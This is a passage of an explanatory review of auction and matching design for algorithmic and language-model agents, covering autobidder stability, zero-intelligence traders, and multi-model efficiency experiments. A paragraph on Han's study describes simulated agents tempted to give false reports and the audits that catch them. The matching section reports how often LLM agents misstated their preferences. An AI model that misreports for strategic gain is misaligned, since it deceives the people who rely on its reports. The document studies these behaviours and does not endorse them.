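| Autobidders with a return target, adjusting gradually | Multipliers settle at 1 | Two bidders settle, three or more can cycle |

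Mixing the two rules can also stabilise autobidders. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated two linked rings of three bidders and charged winners a weighted average of their own bid and the second-highest bid. The bidders cycled when the second-highest bid had nearly all the weight. The swings shrank as that weight fell, and they stopped when it reached about 85%.

The threshold depends on the market. In the single ring of three bidders with fixed values, the equilibrium becomes stable when the second-highest bid's share falls below 80%. A bidder that raises its multiplier then pays more for the ads it already wins, which directly uses up its slack. For the equilibrium to be stable, this self-correction must outweigh the effect that returns around the ring.

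First-price bidding may become less stable if software can set a separate bid for each ad. Using one multiplier for every ad is the best strategy in second-price auctions with many small ads, but Paes Leme and colleagues point out that it may not be in first-price auctions. In the ring, a first-price bidder with a multiplier of 1 pays 2 for its favourite ad, although its only rival bids 1. If it could set each bid separately, it could win that ad for just over 1 and use the savings to overpay for another. Its rivals would then have reason to respond, and bidders would again have an incentive to bid only slightly more than the next-highest bid.

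The payment rule's effect on revenue also depends on the bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) simulated auctions while varying the payment rule, the number of bidders and the algorithms' settings. When Q-learners all valued the item equally, the payment rule made almost no difference to revenue. With contextual bandits, which learn how the best bid depends on the circumstances, second-price auctions raised more revenue than first-price auctions. The opposite was true with software that spreads a fixed budget over many auctions.

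Competition affected revenue more than the algorithms' settings did. In the Q-learning experiments, for example, the number of bidders changed revenue by about 11% to 12% of its average. But a seller who knew the number of bidders would still need to know what kind of software they used before choosing a payment rule.

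## Which explains more, the environment or the design of the agents?

The answer depends on which environments and which designs a study compares. In an experiment that put four language models through five sets of trading rules, neither the rules nor the models explained much more of the variation than the other, and the largest share came from particular combinations of the two. Experiments of this kind test the general claim that environments matter more than agents. But they vary market rules without isolating whether the agents' actions are strategic complements or substitutes, so they can't show how much of any effect comes from that difference.

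### Traders that bid at random

The boldest claim for the environment came from traders that chose every offer at random. In 1993 Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a double auction with these "zero-intelligence" programs. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the idea began when students on a course about computerised trading wanted their teachers to enter a program too. The strategy took one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200, and a buyer bid a random price between 0 and its value. Prices still ended up near the competitive level, and Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain it.

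They measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. A survey by Duffy gives the averages:

| Traders | Efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Random offers at any price | 78.3% |
| Random offers, but none that could make a loss | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Random offers work this well because the traders with the most to gain make acceptable offers more often. If a seller asks for 40, a buyer who values the good at 100 and bids at random up to that value meets the price 60% of the time, while a buyer who values it at 50 meets it only 20% of the time. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's structure produced the efficiency and that human motives and intelligence had at most a minor effect.

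Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the ban on losses is a restriction on the agents' behavior rather than a market rule. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint, but an exchange can only stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, since it has no record of what the good is worth to her. If she has 100 and values the good at 60, the exchange will let her bid 80, so any refusal to do so is her own choice. On this reading, the rise from 78.3% to 98.7% came from a change in agent design while the auction stayed the same.

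Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices converged. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with the random traders and 1.70 with people. With programs that learned from past offers in a simple way, it was 1.74.

Another objection attributes the efficiency to the environment after all, but to a rule that few people had noticed. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so traders who had drawn a poor price could draw again. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated 200 random traders with and without this rule. Efficiency averaged 91.0% with the rule, but fell to 49.7% when offers stayed in place and each trader could make only one.

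Random traders also do badly in some other markets. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that random traders' average price can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that a little learning brings it much closer. Duffy describes a market studied by Van Boening and Wilcox in which sellers paid a large cost only if they decided to take part. People were less efficient there than in an ordinary double auction, and random traders did significantly worse than people. Sunder later accepted that traders' intelligence matters for some outcomes and not for others. Even in a very simple model with one worthwhile trade, random traders' efficiency can fall to about 80%.

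### What a fair comparison needs

Gode and Sunder compared kinds of trader within one type of auction, so their experiment couldn't show how much a different type of auction would have changed the result. A fair comparison tests several designs, each in the same several environments. If each model trades in only one market, nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from the market.

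The study also needs to use the same outcome measure throughout, because a change of rules can greatly affect prices without affecting efficiency.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the environments and the designs vary by comparable amounts. Replacing a person with a random number generator changes the design far more than replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini. The European Central Bank study that stressed AI architecture compared a trial-and-error learner with a language model, and those differ much more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models compared in the feedback experiments. No common unit measures both a change of model and a change of rules. A reasonable substitute is to compare the effect of switching between models that people actually use with the effect of switching between rules that a market's designer could realistically choose.

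### Four models and five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, comes close to meeting these requirements. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The most they could gain together was 120, from three trades, and the competitive price was between 65 and 70. These numbers stayed the same while the trading rules changed:

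- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed offer, and the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- **Posted offers:** sellers post prices, and each buyer accepts one or passes.
- **Posted bids:** buyers post prices, and each seller accepts one or passes.
- **Continuous double auction:** agents arrive in random order, and each can accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass.
- **Bilateral bargaining:** the market pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

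The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules. The table shows efficiency in per cent:

| Institution | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
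| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

Chupilkin argues that the rules are as important as the agents. To check this, we did our own breakdown of the variation among the 20 results, measured by their squared distances from the overall average. Differences between the institutions' averages account for about 32% of the variation, differences between the models' averages for about 22%, and the combination of model and institution for the remaining 46%.

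Gemini's result in the continuous double auction illustrates the last figure, because the averages for Gemini and for the auction predict it badly. Gemini's average is 1 point below the overall average, and the auction's is 1.7 points above. If the two effects added up, Gemini would achieve about 70.5% in that auction. It achieved 35.2%, but had a perfect score in the call market. Some of the 46% is also sampling noise, since each result averages only ten markets.

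The split changes completely with the choice of models or institutions, again by this reference's own arithmetic:

| Results included | Between institutions | Between models | Combination and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini only | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Posted offers and posted bids only | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| All except Gemini | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The environment would appear to explain nearly everything if only the two GPT models were tested, while the choice of model would appear to do so if all four models were tested in only the two posted-price markets. The large combined share depends almost entirely on Gemini, so it could be much smaller or larger with four other models.

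The answer depends just as much on which outcome is measured. Posted offers and posted bids were almost equally efficient, but buyers received 83.7% of the gains under posted offers and 14.3% under posted bids. The side that posted prices made generous offers, so the other side received most of the gains. Bilateral bargaining had the lowest efficiency, yet its prices were the closest to the competitive range. Prices exist only for completed trades, so they didn't reflect the many worthwhile trades that never happened.

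Part of the institutions' effect would occur with any agents. If everyone in the call market bid their true value or cost, they would achieve all the possible gains. In bilateral bargaining, even perfect bargainers would average only 84% of those gains, because random pairing sometimes matches the buyer with the highest value to the seller with the highest cost. Gemini came close to that limit at 81%, but the two GPT models fell almost 30 points below it because of how they bargained.

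Some market rules affect very different agents in similar ways. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders were more efficient in a call market, which collects all the offers before arranging any trades. Three of Chupilkin's four models also did better in the call market than in the continuous double auction, but the fourth, Claude Sonnet, did 18 points worse.

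None of the 32% can be attributed to whether the agents' actions are strategic complements or substitutes, because switching from the call market to bargaining simultaneously changes what agents can see, whom they can trade with and how offers become trades. Efficiency over five periods also doesn't show whether the agents' offers were settling, cycling or diverging.

### Better rules or a better model?

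*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compares how much a stronger model and better rules for sharing information improve a group of agents. Most of the tasks are puzzles that the agents solve together, not markets. In one puzzle, each of 16 cards gives a clue about which of 12 answers is correct, such as "neither K nor E", and no agent sees enough cards to find the answer alone.

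Under Han's rules, each agent copied out its clues in a fixed format, software checked the copies against the original cards, and the model then answered from the combined table. With these rules, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, beat the larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, by 58 percentage points. Both systems made five calls to their model, so the smaller one didn't win just by getting more attempts, but each call to a larger model takes more computation.

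Han also tested whether the procedure helped by itself or only because of the information it delivered. When three agents had two cards each, the group followed the same steps but found the answer only 26% of the time. The group always found the answer when four agents had four cards each, which covered all 16.

In another task, several agents reported the same wrong clue. Voting and debate didn't help, because they gave the mistake more weight. Checking each report against its source let the small model beat the large one by 68 points.

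Stronger models sometimes made the rules unnecessary. Han gave three frontier models other tasks, which involved out-of-date information, experts of varying reliability and agents with a motive to mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a lot from valid rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro benefited less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't benefit at all. Han argues that a capable model can do for itself what a simple rule would have done. If so, the balance between environment and design isn't fixed, and some rules will matter less as models improve. However, these weren't the tasks in which the small model had beaten the large one, and reasoning can't replace a rule that supplies clues the agent would otherwise never see.

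In Han's simulation of agents tempted to give false reports, auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Giving the agents better private information instead raised it to only 40%. If audits couldn't detect false reports, even the harshest penalty made no difference. But when Han offered real language models the same temptation, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. The benefit of auditing therefore depended on how Han had programmed the simulated agents.

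These results show that good rules can help more than a much larger model, but they don't show how often this happens. Han built each task around a weakness and then tested a rule designed to fix it, which favours the rules. The two Llama models also span only part of the range available today.

### Matching without prices

Some markets, such as school admissions, match people with places instead of setting prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five LLM applicants seek one place each from five LLM organisations. They compared free negotiation with five standard matching mechanisms, using GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent knew all the others' preferences.

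In this field, a matching is stable if no applicant and organisation would both prefer each other to their current partners. The term describes a final result, not a process that settles down over time.

The best-known matching mechanism is deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice, and each organisation provisionally keeps the applicant it likes most and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and so on until no one is rejected. In every setting, at least 86% of the resulting matchings were stable. When the agents instead negotiated in randomly chosen pairs, at most 60% were stable in any setting. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, the share was mostly below 70% but reached 99% or 100% in a few settings, so deferred acceptance wasn't always needed for stability.

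The effect of a mechanism also depended on who was using it. Applicants using deferred acceptance can never gain by misreporting their preferences, because an early application doesn't cost them a later one. A variant of it gives some applicants better places but occasionally rewards a false ranking. Hoshino and colleagues compared how often LLM agents told the truth with results from an earlier experiment on people:

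| Truthful rankings | People | LLM agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred acceptance | About 55% | 95% |
| The variant | About 70% | 87% |

People were more honest under the variant, while the language models were more honest under the original, as theory predicts. A designer who relied on the experiments with people would have chosen the wrong mechanism for getting honest answers from these models.

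The two models also responded differently to a change of mechanism. Under another mechanism, top trading cycles, organisations in effect give their favourite applicants a claim to a place, and applicants swap these claims. Applicants again do best by reporting their true preferences. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under this mechanism than under the variant of deferred acceptance, while Gemini was less honest. GPT-5.2 also reported its true preferences less often when the prompt described a job market instead of schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were identical.

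None of this mattered much under random serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns in a random order and each gets their favourite remaining place. The decision is so easy for applicants that the agents gave truthful rankings at least 99% of the time, whichever model they used and whatever story the prompt contained. In at least 99% of matchings in every setting, no applicant could have had a better place without another getting a worse one. But the matchings are often unstable, because the mechanism doesn't take the organisations' preferences into account.
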